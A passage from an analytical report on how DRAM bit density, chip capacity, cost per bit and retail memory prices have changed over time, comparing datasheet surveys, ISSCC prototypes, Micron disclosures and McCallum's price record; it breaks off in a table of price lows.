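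To compare recent growth with what came before, the record needs a dividing point. Samsung's 18 nm (1x) process, which was in commercial chips by 2017, is a convenient one. Phone memory made on it had a density of 0.189 Gb/mm². From Hitachi's chip to that level, density grew by 36% a year:

(0.189 × 2³⁰ ÷ 2,540)^(1/37) = 1.36

Bit density then grew 2.3-fold in seven years, or 13% a year, to reach 0.436 Gb/mm² in Samsung's 1b. The annual rate would be 15% if this took six years and 11% if it took eight.

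The rate also depends on the manufacturer chosen. Micron reached 0.435 Gb/mm² with 1β in late 2022, almost two years before Samsung's 1b phone chip. If the period ends with Micron's chip, the industry's highest density rose 16% a year. Micron's own density rose faster. SemiWiki lists Micron's densest 8-gigabit chip at the 1x stage at 0.167 Gb/mm², which makes the increase by 1β 2.6-fold, or about 19% a year if the 1x chip also dates from 2017. But part of that gain came from catching up with rivals, and the two chips belong to different DRAM families. For the industry as a whole, 13% a year is a reasonable central figure, with a range of 11–16%.

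### The datasheet survey

Minesh Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2024) compiled the most systematic record of chip capacity in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*. They collected 58 datasheets from 19 manufacturers, dated 1970 to 2021, and calculated an "exponential growth factor" of 0.341 per year for 1970–2000 and 0.278 for 2000–2020.

A factor of 0.341 could mean growth of 34.1% a year. It could also be the exponent r in e^(rt), the continuous rate, which would make it 41% a year. Their list of chips settles the matter. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of capacity for the 30 chips up to 2000 has a slope of 0.335. Growth of 34.1% a year would give a slope of only 0.293, so the published factors are continuous rates:

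e^0.341 = 1.41, or 41% a year, a doubling every 2.0 years

e^0.278 = 1.32, or 32% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years

Taken at face value, this is a mild slowdown. However, the same fit to the 29 chips from 2000 to 2020 has a slope of 0.38, which would mean that growth sped up. That slope is too steep because of the mix of chips. Ten of the 29 date from 2000 and 2001, and several of those belong to older product lines, with capacities as low as 1 megabit when 256-megabit chips already existed. The later datasheets are mostly for chips at or near the largest capacity of their time. Averaging the chips within each five-year period before fitting gives slopes of 0.37 for the earlier decades and 0.28 for the later ones, which again indicates a slowdown. The survey's average chip is therefore a weak basis for any claim about how the pace of growth changed.

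The largest chip on the list at each date is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on how many old products happen to be in the sample:

- From 1 kilobit in 1970 to 256 megabits in 1999, capacity grew by 54% a year.
- From 256 megabits in 1999 to 4 gigabits in 2010, it grew by 29% a year.
- From 4 gigabits in 2010 to 16 gigabits in 2021, it grew by 13% a year.

The fastest and slowest of these rates are close to those in Bertolazzi's three phases, but the middle rate is lower (29%, against Bertolazzi's 41%). The 256-megabit chip of 1999 was far ahead of anything else on the list, which raises the first rate and lowers the second.

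The survey has also led to two opposite conclusions. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2022) used the same datasheets and the same two factors in *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems*, and wrote that capacity had "improved relatively consistently". They were arguing that access times had barely improved, and capacity growth looked strong by comparison. By 2024 they were writing that growth had "slowed down markedly since 2010". The two factors compare the years before and after 2000, so they can't support that date, but the largest chips on their list do.

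### Twofold in a decade

*The Memory Wall*, by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, gives the most pessimistic estimate. It reports that density rose just over a hundredfold per decade at its peak and only twofold in the decade to 2024.

The hundredfold figure comes from an 18-month doubling time, which was the old pace for chip capacity. The article gives this doubling time once for bit density and once for capacity per chip, as if they were the same. Density probably never kept up that pace for long. It grew by an average of 36% a year from 1980 to 2017, or about 21-fold per decade.

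The twofold figure also fits chip capacity better than density. The 8-gigabit chip appeared in 2014, and Patel and colleagues note that the most common chip in 2024 held 16 gigabits. Density rose by more than that. Samsung's step from 20 nm to 18 nm added a third, and its phone chips then gained 2.3-fold between 1x and 1b, for a total of about threefold. A comparison with older processes gives a larger gain. Choe matches CXMT's first process, with an F of 23.8 nm and a density of 0.101 Gb/mm², to the "2y" generation of the three leading manufacturers. If that was roughly the state of the art in 2014, when conference prototypes were at 25–29 nm, density rose 4.3-fold by 2024. Threefold to 4.3-fold in ten years is 12–16% a year, the same range as in the teardowns since 1x.

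Real chips can still show a twofold gain, depending on which two are compared. SK hynix's 1a DDR5 chip, at 0.304 Gb/mm², is twice as dense as the 8-gigabit chip from the company's second 21 nm process. DDR5 lowered density when it was introduced, and much of what manufacturers sell comes from older nodes, so the average chip sold in 2024 may have been only two or three times as dense as the average chip sold in 2014. But Patel and colleagues also write that density has "stagnated" since the 10 nm-class nodes began, and the 2.3-fold gain from 1x to 1b contradicts that.

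The paper's comparison with logic chips (processors) needs the same correction. The paper estimates that logic density has recently grown 30–40% every two years, or 14–18% a year, and presents DRAM as far behind, with density doubling once a decade. At the corrected rate of 13% a year, DRAM density grows only slightly more slowly than logic density.

### Prototypes at the ISSCC conference

*Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends* (Adrian, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to SemiAnalysis. It summarizes an older analysis of prototype chips that manufacturers presented at the annual International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC). The density of these prototypes grew by a factor of about 1.23 a year from 1999 to 2023, or tenfold in 11 years. Their feature size halved about every seven years from 1998 to 2023, compared with about every six years before 1998. According to this analysis,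 scaling has been slightly slower since 1998 but has continued at an almost constant rate.

The two trends agree, since halving F every seven years makes room for four times as many cells, or 22% more a year. But the density series has no second source. ISSCC's own reviews from 2020 (Daly, Fujino and Smith, *Through the Looking Glass*) and 2023 (ISSCC) chart DRAM bandwidth and flash density, but not DRAM density.

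Prototypes are also an uneven guide to what manufacturers sell. According to Adrian, the capacity of the largest prototype chip grew eightfold between 1995 and 2014, or 11% a year. Commercial chips grew much faster over the same period because the 1995 prototype was so far ahead of the chips then on sale. The largest prototype held 8 gigabits in 2014, which implies 1 gigabit in 1995. In the datasheet survey, the first 1-gigabit chip dates from 2007 and the first 8-gigabit chip from 2015. The survey is only a sample, so the first commercial 1-gigabit chip may well be older than 2007, but the lead of prototypes over products clearly shrank, from several years to about one.

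If the 1999 prototypes were also ahead of commercial chips in density, the density series starts too high. It would then understate how fast commercial density grew in the 2000s and make the later slowdown look smaller than it was.

Adrian also writes that chip capacity grew faster after 2014, but supports this with two contradictory figures, a doubling in eight years and a yearly growth factor of 1.32. Doubling in eight years requires a yearly factor of 1.09, while 1.32 would produce ninefold growth. The 2023 ISSCC review mentions a 24-gigabit DDR5 chip, three times the 2014 capacity. Threefold growth in nine years is 13% a year, only slightly faster than the earlier 11%.

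### Linear and logarithmic charts

The main argument in Adrian's article is about how people draw the trend. On a linear chart, DRAM feature sizes seem to fall steeply until about 2010 and then level off, but much of this is an effect of the axis. If feature size halves every seven years and ends at 12 nm in 2023, it starts at about 143 nm in 1998. It falls by 99 nm in the first 12 years, to 44 nm, and by only 32 nm in the next 13, although the percentage change per year is the same throughout.

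A linear chart of density can make scaling appear to have accelerated, whereas a linear chart of feature size can make it appear to have ended. Between 1x and 1b, Samsung added 0.247 Gb/mm² in seven years, more than the 0.189 Gb/mm² that the industry had taken almost half a century to reach. The density curve therefore turns sharply upward during the slowest percentage growth on record.

A logarithmic scale is the right way to draw the trend because equal percentage changes take up equal distances and steady growth is a straight line. Adrian is correct that the linear charts exaggerate. But a single straight line across 24 years gives only an average rate, and growth can change a good deal in that time without looking very different from the line.

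### Did growth slow after 2016?

Feature size gives a simple test. If scaling continued at the old rate, F should have halved as quickly after 2016 as before:

halving time = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(F at start ÷ F at end)

For prototypes, Adrian lists 25 nm in 2016, and the series ends in 2023 with 1β, which the article gives as 12 nm. The halving time over those seven years is 7 × 0.693 ÷ ln(25 ÷ 12) = 6.6 years, slightly shorter than the long-run figure of seven years.

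Both endpoints of this comparison are questionable, though. The 12 nm figure is nominal. TechInsights measured 13.1 nm in Micron's 1β chip, and using that value lengthens the halving time to 7.5 years. The 25 nm starting figure has a larger effect. In 2017, when ISSCC prototypes were at 20–21 nm, Choe was already measuring Samsung's 18 nm process in a commercial chip. Prototypes had fallen behind the best products, so their later catch-up looked like fast scaling.

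Commercial chips fail the test:

| Period | Feature size | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 2017 | 3 µm (Hitachi) to 18 nm (Samsung) | 5.0 years |
| 1998 to 2017 | about 143 nm (start of the prototype line) to 18 nm (Samsung) | 6.4 years |
| 2017 to late 2022 | 18 nm (Samsung) to 13.1 nm (Micron) | 12 years |
| 2017 to 2024 | 18 nm to 12.5 nm (both Samsung) | 13 years |

The time it takes the feature size, F, to halve has roughly doubled, to 13 years. At that rate, about 11% more cells fit in a given area each year. Samsung's density grew slightly faster, at 13% a year, because its cells and supporting circuits also became somewhat more compact relative to F.

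A straight line could fit the prototypes as well as it does even if growth slowed late in the period. Suppose the line rises 23% a year from 1999 and ends in 2023 at 0.435 Gb/mm², the density of Micron's 1β. It then starts at 0.0030 Gb/mm². Samsung's 1x chip had a density of 0.189 Gb/mm² in 2017. If density passed through that point, it grew 26% a year before 2017 and 15% a year afterward, but the average over the whole period is still 23%.

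In 2017 the straight line would be at 0.126 Gb/mm², so the Samsung chip is 50% above it. On a logarithmic chart that covers a 144-fold range, that gap is only 8% of the chart's height. Chips from the same manufacturer and node can differ by almost as much. For example, Samsung's 1b phone chip is 41% denser than its 1b graphics chip. A bend of this size is easy to miss among scattered points, even though it means that growth fell by almost half.

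The exact date of the slowdown is harder to establish. Capacity growth slowed around 2010. The density figures show slower growth after 2017, but the rough estimate of 12–16% a year for 2014–2024 suggests that density growth had already slowed by the mid-2010s. This report has too few measured densities of commercial chips between the late 1990s and 2014 to determine whether growth fell suddenly or gradually.

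### Yearly rates by measure and period

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip capacity** | | | |
| Historical pace (Hitachi's engineers) | up to 1990 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Second phase (Bertolazzi) | – | 41% | 2 years |
| Latest phase (Bertolazzi) | up to 2024 | 19% | 4 years |
| All surveyed chips (Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues) | 1970–2000 | 41% | 2.0 years |
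| All surveyed chips (Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues) | 2000–2020 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Largest surveyed chip | 1970–1999 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Largest surveyed chip | 1999–2010 | 29% | 2.8 years |
| Largest surveyed chip | 2010–2021 | 13% | 5.5 years |
| Growth from the 8-gigabit chip (Ma and Patterson) | from 2014 | under 15% | over 5 years |
| Largest ISSCC prototype | 1995–2014 | 11% | 6.6 years |
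| Largest ISSCC prototype | 2014–2023 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| **Bit density** | | | |
| Commercial chips, Hitachi to Samsung 1x | 1980–2017 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| ISSCC prototypes (Adrian) | 1999–2023 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Samsung phone chips, 1x to 1b | 2017–2024 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| SemiAnalysis estimate | 2014–2024 | 7% | 10 years |

Ma and Patterson's claim holds for chip capacity, as does the datasheet survey's finding that capacity growth has slowed since 2010. However, the survey's figure of 32% a year for 2000–2020 is far above the present rate. SemiAnalysis is right that the slowdown is severe, but its twofold gain in a decade describes the capacity of the most common chip. A better estimate for density is a threefold to fourfold gain over the decade.

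The prototype series gives a plausible average growth rate for the past quarter-century and is good evidence that scaling didn't stop in 2010, but it doesn't show that growth has stayed constant. At 23% a year, density would rise eightfold in the next ten years, compared with 3.4-fold at 13%.

Growth in capacity and density has slowed by similar amounts when each is compared with its own earlier rate. The doubling time for the capacity of the largest chip rose from 1.6 years before 1999 to 5.5 years after 2010, and the doubling time for density rose from 2.3 years before 2017 to 5.8 years since. The order-of-magnitude slowdown appears only when one compares capacity growth in its fastest years with a low estimate of density growth today.

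## Why a denser chip no longer cuts cost per bit as much

Bit density has grown about 13% a year since 2017. If the cost of processing a wafer had stayed the same, cost per bit would have fallen by 11–12% a year (1 ÷ 1.13 = 0.885). But Micron expected its costs for ordinary DRAM to fall by only about 5–9% a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Most of the gap is probably because wafers cost more to process with each new node.

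### How wafer cost offsets density

At constant yield, a new node multiplies cost per bit by:

(1 + increase in wafer cost) ÷ (1 + increase in density)

If a new node raises density by 35% and wafer cost by 10%, each bit costs 1.10 ÷ 1.35 = 0.815 times as much as before, a cut of about 18.5%. With a new node every two years, cost per bit falls by just under 10% a year. If wafer cost rises by 30% instead, the cut shrinks to about 4% per node, or 2% a year.

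The yearly fall in cost per bit for other combinations, again with two years per node, is:

| Density gain per node | Same wafer cost | Wafer 10% dearer | Wafer 20% dearer | Wafer 30% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 19% |
| 50% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| 35% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 2% rise |

The 29% in the first row matches the historical rate that ITRS gave. When density doubled with every node, a 10% increase in wafer cost offset only about an eighth of the yearly saving. With a 25% density gain, which is close to the recent average, the same increase offsets about two-fifths of the saving. Wafer cost therefore matters much more now, even if it rises no faster than before.

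Longer gaps between nodes also slow the yearly decline in cost per bit. If the node in the first example takes two and a half years to arrive, its 18% cut amounts to 8% a year.

### Repeated patterning and extra masks

To make each layer of a chip, manufacturers project a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etch or treat the areas the coating leaves uncovered. For a long time, better light sources and lenses let them print finer lines with about the same number of masks. Scotten Jones of the consultancy IC Knowledge has modelled DRAM wafer costs. In an early version of his model, which SemiWiki published when 20 nm was the newest generation, wafer cost has no clear upward trend until 32 nm.

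Standard optical tools use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and can't print lines with a half-pitch much below 40 nm in one exposure. Manufacturers get around this limit by patterning the same layer several times. They can divide the pattern between two or more masks. They can also print lines at twice the final pitch, coat the side walls with a thin film, and remove the lines, so that the remaining film forms a pattern twice as fine. Both methods add deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection steps.

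The circuits around the cells have also become more complicated. In *Economics in the 3D Era*, Jones (2020) attributes the growth in DRAM mask counts partly to the wider range of transistor types in these circuits. Faster and more efficient chips need transistors that switch on at different voltages, and manufacturers use extra masks to make each type. In his accompanying SemiWiki article, Jones gives this as the cause of a big jump in mask counts between 2x and 2y, two generations in the 20–30 nm range. So part of the extra wafer cost pays for speed and lower power consumption, which cost per bit doesn't measure.

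Flash memory uses its masks more efficiently than DRAM does. Jones forecast that the average flash process would go from 42 masks in 2017 to 73 in 2025, while the number of stacked memory layers rose from 60 to 512. Flash could have 8.5 times as many layers with only 1.7 times as many masks because manufacturers can etch a hole through many layers with a single mask. DRAM has only one layer of cells, so extra masks can increase its density only by making the pattern finer.

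### EUV lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print in one exposure a pattern that would otherwise take three or more optical exposures, according to Jones (2018) in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. He put each exposure at about a day and a half, so replacing three with one would save about three days. But he thought EUV would probably not reduce costs at first. He expected manufacturers to adopt it for shorter production times, better alignment and cleaner patterns.

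Samsung was the first to use EUV for DRAM, at the 1x node according to Jones's article but at 1z according to his slides. A roadmap in a talk published by EUV Litho may explain the discrepancy, because it lists EUV at 1x only for customer qualification, then for one layer at 1z and most of the critical layers at 1α and 1β.

Micron adopted EUV later, at 1γ, after using optical patterning through 1β. In 2020 Jones did not expect the company to use EUV at all. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) says the company will use more EUV at the next node, 1δ, partly because the newest machines make better use of cleanroom space. Micron was early with 1α and 1β without EUV, so repeated optical patterning was probably still competitive on cost until about 2025.

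EUV has not brought a jump in density either. Patel and colleagues note that density rose little when Samsung introduced it at 1z and SK hynix at 1a. The first EUV layers mostly replaced optical patterning that manufacturers already knew how to do, so a large gain was unlikely.

SK hynix researcher Seo Jae Wook has also said EUV is less useful than once thought with today's 6F² cells. He said upright transistors or 3D DRAM could halve the cost of the EUV steps. The Tom's Hardware headline *SK hynix says its 3D DRAM is half as expensive to produce* goes further than his statement, which covers only those steps. If EUV made up 20% of the cost of a wafer, for example, halving it would reduce the wafer's cost by only 10%.

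EUV exposure also varies randomly. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. The number that land on a tiny spot varies by chance, which can leave a contact hole closed or merge it with its neighbour. A higher dose reduces the variation but takes longer, so each machine processes fewer wafers per hour. In *Mask-Wafer Co-Optimization for High-NA EUV Readiness in Advanced DRAM*, Micron engineer Vineet Nair writes that DRAM production already operates near these limits. Manufacturers are now evaluating High-NA EUV, which uses wider-angle optics to print finer details, but Nair expects it to make the patterns more sensitive to small errors in the mask.

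### Deeper capacitors

Narrower, taller capacitors also make wafers more expensive. A deeper hole takes longer to etch, so a factory needs more etching machines to process the same number of wafers. The longer etch also wears away more of the hard mask, the protective layer on top, so the mask has to be thicker. A thicker hard mask needs thicker photoresist, which is harder to pattern finely. After etching, manufacturers have to line the whole depth of the hole with several defect-free films, each a few nanometres thick.

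Tall capacitors can also lean or collapse, so manufacturers hold them in place with a mesh of silicon nitride. Jones's slides show one mesh at 48 nm and two at 18 nm.

Published height-to-width ratios suggest how much harder the etch has become. Semiconductor Engineering gave a maximum of 30:1 when 1z was the newest node, while reports on recent processes give 45:1 to 100:1.

Manufacturers have avoided making capacitors even taller by storing less charge in each one. SemiWiki's article from the 20 nm generation put the minimum capacitance at about 25 femtofarads, roughly four times that of a current cell.

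### Yield and factory capacity

The low initial yield of a new node can cancel its cost advantage for a while. Suppose it puts 30% more bits on a wafer that costs 10% more, and the old node yields 90%. The two nodes have the same cost per working bit when the new one yields 76%:

0.90 × 1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.76

Below that yield, the denser chip costs more per bit. At the 50% yield that Ahmad and colleagues estimated for Samsung's 1c in 2025, each bit would cost about 52% more than on the old node.

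Slow yield improvement isn't a problem for every manufacturer at every node, even though extra steps should slow it by making engineers wait longer for each test wafer and giving them more places to look for defects. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports that 1γ reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous generation, though it doesn't define "mature".

Extra steps also reduce the number of wafers a factory can process. Micron converted idle machines to its newest nodes during the 2023 slump, and the higher step count permanently reduced its wafer capacity, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). If a new process needs 15% more machine time per wafer, the cost of machines and the building rises 15% per wafer. Micron said in 2025 that adding wafer capacity was becoming more expensive worldwide, so building new factories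 doesn't easily solve the problem.

### Jones's cost index

The 2020 version of Jones's model combines all these steps to estimate cost per bit. It simulates the equipment, materials and labour each manufacturer would need to work out the wafer cost, then divides that by bit density. Cost per bit used to fall to 0.70 of its previous value with each node. Jones found that it was now falling only to 0.87, because mask counts were rising while density grew more slowly. He dates the slowdown in density to around 2015, which supports the rough evidence from the previous section that it had begun by the middle of the decade.

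The saving in cost per bit fell from 30% per node in the earlier period to 13% since the 1x node. By a rough calculation, slower density growth accounts for 10 of those 17 percentage points and more expensive wafers account for the other seven. This assumes that wafer cost was constant in the earlier period, so that the 30% saving came entirely from a 43% rise in density per node (1/0.70 = 1.43). Since 1x, density has risen about 25% per node, which would cut cost per bit by 20% if wafer cost were constant. A saving of only 13% implies that wafers have become about 9% more expensive per node (0.87 × 1.25 = 1.09).

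Jones's model assumes a new factory in every case, with a capacity of 75,000 wafers a month. Real manufacturers convert old factories and keep using machines they have already paid for. The model also leaves out yield, testing and packaging, so a new node looks better in the model than it is in practice during its first year or two. In 2020, the figures for 1a and later nodes were forecasts, based partly on the wrong assumption that Micron would not use EUV.

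Of the three chip types Jones modelled, he expected cost to fall least in DRAM. He expected cost per transistor in logic chips to keep falling by 28% with each node for several more nodes, and flash cost per bit to fall by 30% with each generation until chips reached 300 to 400 layers.

TechInsights' *Strategic Cost and Price Model* (2026), which has the same name as Jones's model, extends the DRAM forecasts beyond 2030, but the public summary contains no cost figures.

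### What Micron has disclosed

Micron has told investors how much its DRAM costs change. These statements are better evidence of the slowdown than prices, because estimating costs from prices requires guessing the profit margin.

Such a guess can be very wrong. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was −9% in the last quarter of fiscal 2023. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that it was 87% three years later. A dollar of sales therefore cost Micron $1.09 to produce in 2023 and $0.13 in 2026. The 35% margin that ITRS assumed would give $0.65 in both years, which is 40% too low for 2023 and five times the actual cost for 2026.

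Micron's fiscal year ends around the beginning of September. In the table, "wafer processing" means what Micron calls front-end cost, and "all-in" is the company's own term for total cost. Micron doesn't state the unit, but memory manufacturers normally mean cost per bit. The company left HBM out of its fiscal 2025 forecast, which it repeated in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). It gave no yearly percentage for fiscal 2026 in its December or March remarks, and Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) mention only "lower cost" in the following quarter.

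| Fiscal year | Source | Fall in DRAM cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Micron, December 2023 | Mid to high single digits, forecast | Wafer processing, no mention of HBM |
| 2024 | Micron, March 2024 | Mid to high single digits, forecast | Wafer processing without HBM |
| 2024 | Micron, June 2024 | High single digits, forecast | Wafer processing without HBM |
| 2024 | Micron, September 2024 | High end of the original forecast, result | Wafer processing, no mention of HBM |
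| 2025 | Micron, December 2024 | Mid to high single digits, forecast | Wafer processing without HBM |
| 2025 | Micron, September 2025 | Low single digits, result | All-in, with HBM |
| 2026 | Micron, December 2025 | No yearly figure | – |

Micron also said it expects DRAM cost per bit to fall by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year over the long term. That agrees well with Jones's index, which falls 13% every two years, or 6.7% a year. At that rate, cost per bit takes ten years to halve, compared with two years at the old ITRS rate. Cost per bit is still falling in both sources, which contradicts the view in *The Future of Memory* that newer DRAM nodes no longer make the cell cheaper.

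The forecasts give a second estimate of how fast wafer cost rises. If cost per bit falls 5–9% a year for two years while bits per wafer increase by 30%, as Micron reports for 1γ, then each wafer costs 8–17% more. The 9% from Jones's index is within that range.

Micron expected its flash wafer-processing costs to fall by a low-teens percentage in fiscal 2025, about twice the rate it expected for DRAM. The same company made both forecasts for the same year, so general inflation or a change in accounting can't easily explain the difference.

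### How HBM and product mix distort the figures

In fiscal 2025, Micron forecast a fall in cost per bit in the mid to high single digits, in percentage terms, and then reported one in the low single digits. The forecast covered only wafer processing and excluded HBM, while the result covered all costs and included HBM, so the difference doesn't mean Micron missed its target.

HBM costs much more per bit than ordinary DRAM, so even a small increase in its share of output has a large effect on the average. Suppose an HBM bit costs three times as much as an ordinary one and both become 7% cheaper in a year. If HBM's share of bits rises from 1% to 3.7% over that year, the average cost falls by only 2%:

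0.93 × (1 + 2 × 0.037) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.98

The factor of three is an assumption, though it matches Micron's statement that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5. The example shows that the average cost per bit can almost stop falling while every product continues to get cheaper at the same rate. The figures without HBM therefore better measure progress in the manufacturing process, while the figures that include HBM are closer to what Micron spends on an average bit.

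Micron's average cost per bit also depends on how quickly it moves production to a new node. If the new node makes bits 15% cheaper and its share of output rises from zero to half in a year, the average cost falls by 7.5%. If its share rises only to a quarter, the average falls by less than 4%. By June 2024, 1α and 1β made up over 80% of Micron's DRAM bits, so most of the remaining savings had to come from moving from 1α to 1β and then to 1γ.

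Costs also rise when factories are partly idle. Micron cited underused factories as one reason for its losses in fiscal 2023. Busier factories may have contributed to the good result in fiscal 2024, unless Micron excluded this effect from its figures.

Micron's statements about future nodes are less precise and give no percentages. In March 2026 it listed declining growth in bits per wafer from node changes among the reasons for tight supply. In June, Micron (2026) added that memory processes were becoming more complex with every node. The gains Micron announced at launch fell from 40% for 1α to 35% for 1β and just over 30% for 1γ. But Micron later gave 28% for 1α, and with that figure the three nodes show no clear decline. Micron may also have been referring to 1δ. It was explaining very high prices to investors at the time, so it had a reason to stress the limits on supply.

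Micron's gross margins allow a rough estimate of how its cost per bit changed in fiscal 2026. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, Micron had revenue of $11.3 billion and a gross margin of 45.7%, so production cost about $6.1 billion. A year later, revenue of $54.2 billion and a margin of 87% imply a production cost of about $7.0 billion, or 15% more. Micron had expected to ship about 20% more bits in calendar 2026. If shipments grew by that much between the two quarters, cost per bit fell by about 4% (1.15 ÷ 1.20 = 0.96). Rounding in the 87% margin alone means the fall could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, and the estimate covers flash and HBM as well as ordinary DRAM.

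## What price records show, and what they hide

Micron's cost disclosures cover one company and a few recent years, whereas records of memory prices go back to 1957. For half a century, the price of the cheapest memory on sale fell by about a third a year. After 2012 it fell by about a tenth a year, measured from one market low to another or one high to another. Poorly chosen start and end dates can instead give an annual fall of 53% or an annual rise of 14%. A shortage began in late 2025, and by December 2026 a gigabyte cost about as much as it had in late 2010.

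### How the records are built

John C. McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest price record. His website is now offline, but Ma and Patterson reprint the data in an appendix. Each row gives the date, seller, size and price of one memory product, which is meant to be the cheapest per gigabyte at the time. McCallum took most prices from advertisements in BYTE and PC Magazine until 2006, and from the online shop Newegg after that.

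The early rows cover technologies older than DRAM. The first, from 1957, is for transistor circuits that cost $392 per byte, or around $400 billion per gigabyte. Magnetic-core memory follows in 1960. The first DRAM is a 4-kilobyte board for the Altair 8800 computer, which cost $264 in April 1975, or about $69 million per gigabyte. From then to January 2010, when a gigabyte cost $19.50, the price per gigabyte fell by 35% a year. Starting in 1957 instead gives 36%, so the older technologies hardly affect the long-run rate.

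McCallum's price-per-gigabyte column is rounded too coarsely for recent years. For example, it gives $3 for both April and June 2016, although the price fell from $3.12 to $2.81. Dividing each product's price by its size avoids this problem. In the July 2024 row, the size column mistakenly counts only one of the two 32 GB modules sold together for $99.99, which doubles the price per gigabyte from $1.56 to $3.12.

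Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a website maintained by the researcher David Shim, continues the record from mid-2024. It uses Amazon price histories to find the cheapest new consumer module each month. The shop and the selection method both change at that point, so a small jump there may not be a real change in price. The site also converts McCallum's prices per binary megabyte by multiplying by 1,000 rather than 1,024, which makes his part of the series about 2.4% too low. Both parts use listed prices, and nobody knows how many buyers paid them.

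The market research firm Objective Analysis has published average prices per gigabyte for 1991 to 2019. The public numbers are approximate because the research group AI Impacts read them off a graph. AI Impacts did not know where the firm got its data, but thought McCallum's record might be one source.

Contract prices are closer to what manufacturers receive from large customers. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, publishes mobile DRAM prices quarterly and updates spot prices three times a day. It sells much of the historical data to subscribers, which is probably one reason public estimates rely so heavily on retail prices.

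Economists and statistical agencies instead build a price index by following the same products from month to month and linking the price changes, as the economist Kenneth Flamm has done for DRAM. In McCallum's record, for example, the same 64 GB kit cost $259.99 in April 2021 and $229.99 in May, a 12% fall that can't be due to a change of product. But the brand, speed or size changes between most of his rows, so part of any price change between those rows may come from the switch in product.

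Several published price series use McCallum's data. These include AI Impacts' main series, the Stanford series up to mid-2024, Ma and Patterson's DDR figures, and the Our World in Data chart, which gives his prices in 2020 dollars. Because they share a source, their agreement isn't independent evidence that his data are correct.

### AI Impacts' estimate with later data

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, published in 2020, has the best-known estimate of the slowdown. In McCallum's data, the price fell 36% a year from 1957 to 2018 but only 15% a year from 2010. In the Objective Analysis data, it fell 33% a year over the whole period and 12% a year from 2010. At 36% a year, the price falls to a tenth in about five years, compared with 14 years at 15% and about 18 at 12%.

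Later data make it possible to repeat the estimate with different end years. The rates below come from averaging McCallum's prices within each year and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the averages:

| Period | Yearly fall before inflation | Yearly fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 18% | 19% |
| 2010–2018 | 10% | 11% |
| 2010–2021 | 11% | 12% |
| 2010–2024 | 12% | 14% |

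The rate of price decline is much higher if the series ends at the 2016 low than if it ends two years later, when prices were high. Extending the series six years past 2018 raises the rate again. Adding McCallum's last price, from April 2025, and the roughly $13.60 per gigabyte that the cheapest DDR5 kits cost in December 2026 lowers the rate, before adjusting for inflation, from 12% to 8%.

For 2010–2018, this method shows prices falling 11% a year after inflation, compared with AI Impacts' 15%. The difference probably comes from how much weight each method gives to the start of the period. Comparing only the first price of 2010 with the last price of 2018 gives 16% a year after inflation, close to AI Impacts' figure. The average price fell 76% in two years, from $19.33 in 2010 to $4.69 in 2012, and then another 65% over the next 12 years. Much of the fall since 2010 was therefore the end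 of the earlier, faster decline.

Inflation also matters more now that prices are falling more slowly. Between November 2012 and November 2023, US consumer prices rose by a third, or 2.7% a year. Adjusting for this makes little difference to a price that falls by 36% a year, but it turns a 9% annual fall into an 11% one. AI Impacts and Our World in Data have already adjusted for inflation, so adjusting their rates again would count it twice. Micron's cost figures are in current dollars, so they should be compared with prices that haven't been adjusted for inflation.

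### How market cycles distort the rate

McCallum's recorded price rose 2.6-fold, from $3.75 in November 2012 to $9.75 in February 2014. Almost all of the increase must have come from margins, not production costs.

If a comparison starts at a market low and ends at a high, the swing in margins adds to the measured trend:

measured yearly factor = yearly factor for cost × (size of the swing)^(1/years)

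The choice of start and end dates distorts the annual rate of price change most over short periods, but it still matters over ten years. With a 2.6-fold swing, a comparison that starts at a low and ends at a high multiplies the annual price ratio by 1.37 over three years, 1.10 over ten and 1.05 over twenty. Over ten years, that would completely hide a true decline of 9% a year (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00). A comparison from a high to a low would instead make it look like a decline of 17% a year (0.91 ÷ 1.10 = 0.83).

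McCallum's own prices contain extreme cases:

| Start | End | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| High, May 2010 ($24.75) | Low, November 2012 ($3.75) | −53% |
| Low, November 2012 ($3.75) | High, December 2017 ($7.25) | +14% |
| Low, November 2012 ($3.75) | High, April 2021 ($4.06) | +1% |
| High, February 2014 ($9.75) | Low, November 2023 ($1.31) | −19% |

Prices also stood still for about three years in the 1990s, even though DRAM technology was advancing quickly. A 4 MB module cost $105 in October 1992, or $26.25 per megabyte. In December 1995 a megabyte cost $30.88, 18% more. By November 1996 the price had dropped to $5.25. The average decline over the whole four years was 33% a year, about the usual pace at the time.

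### Lows with lows, highs with highs

Comparing similar points in the cycle removes much of this distortion:

| Start | End | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lows** | | | |
| April 2003 ($78.00) | December 2008 ($10.00) | −30% | −32% |
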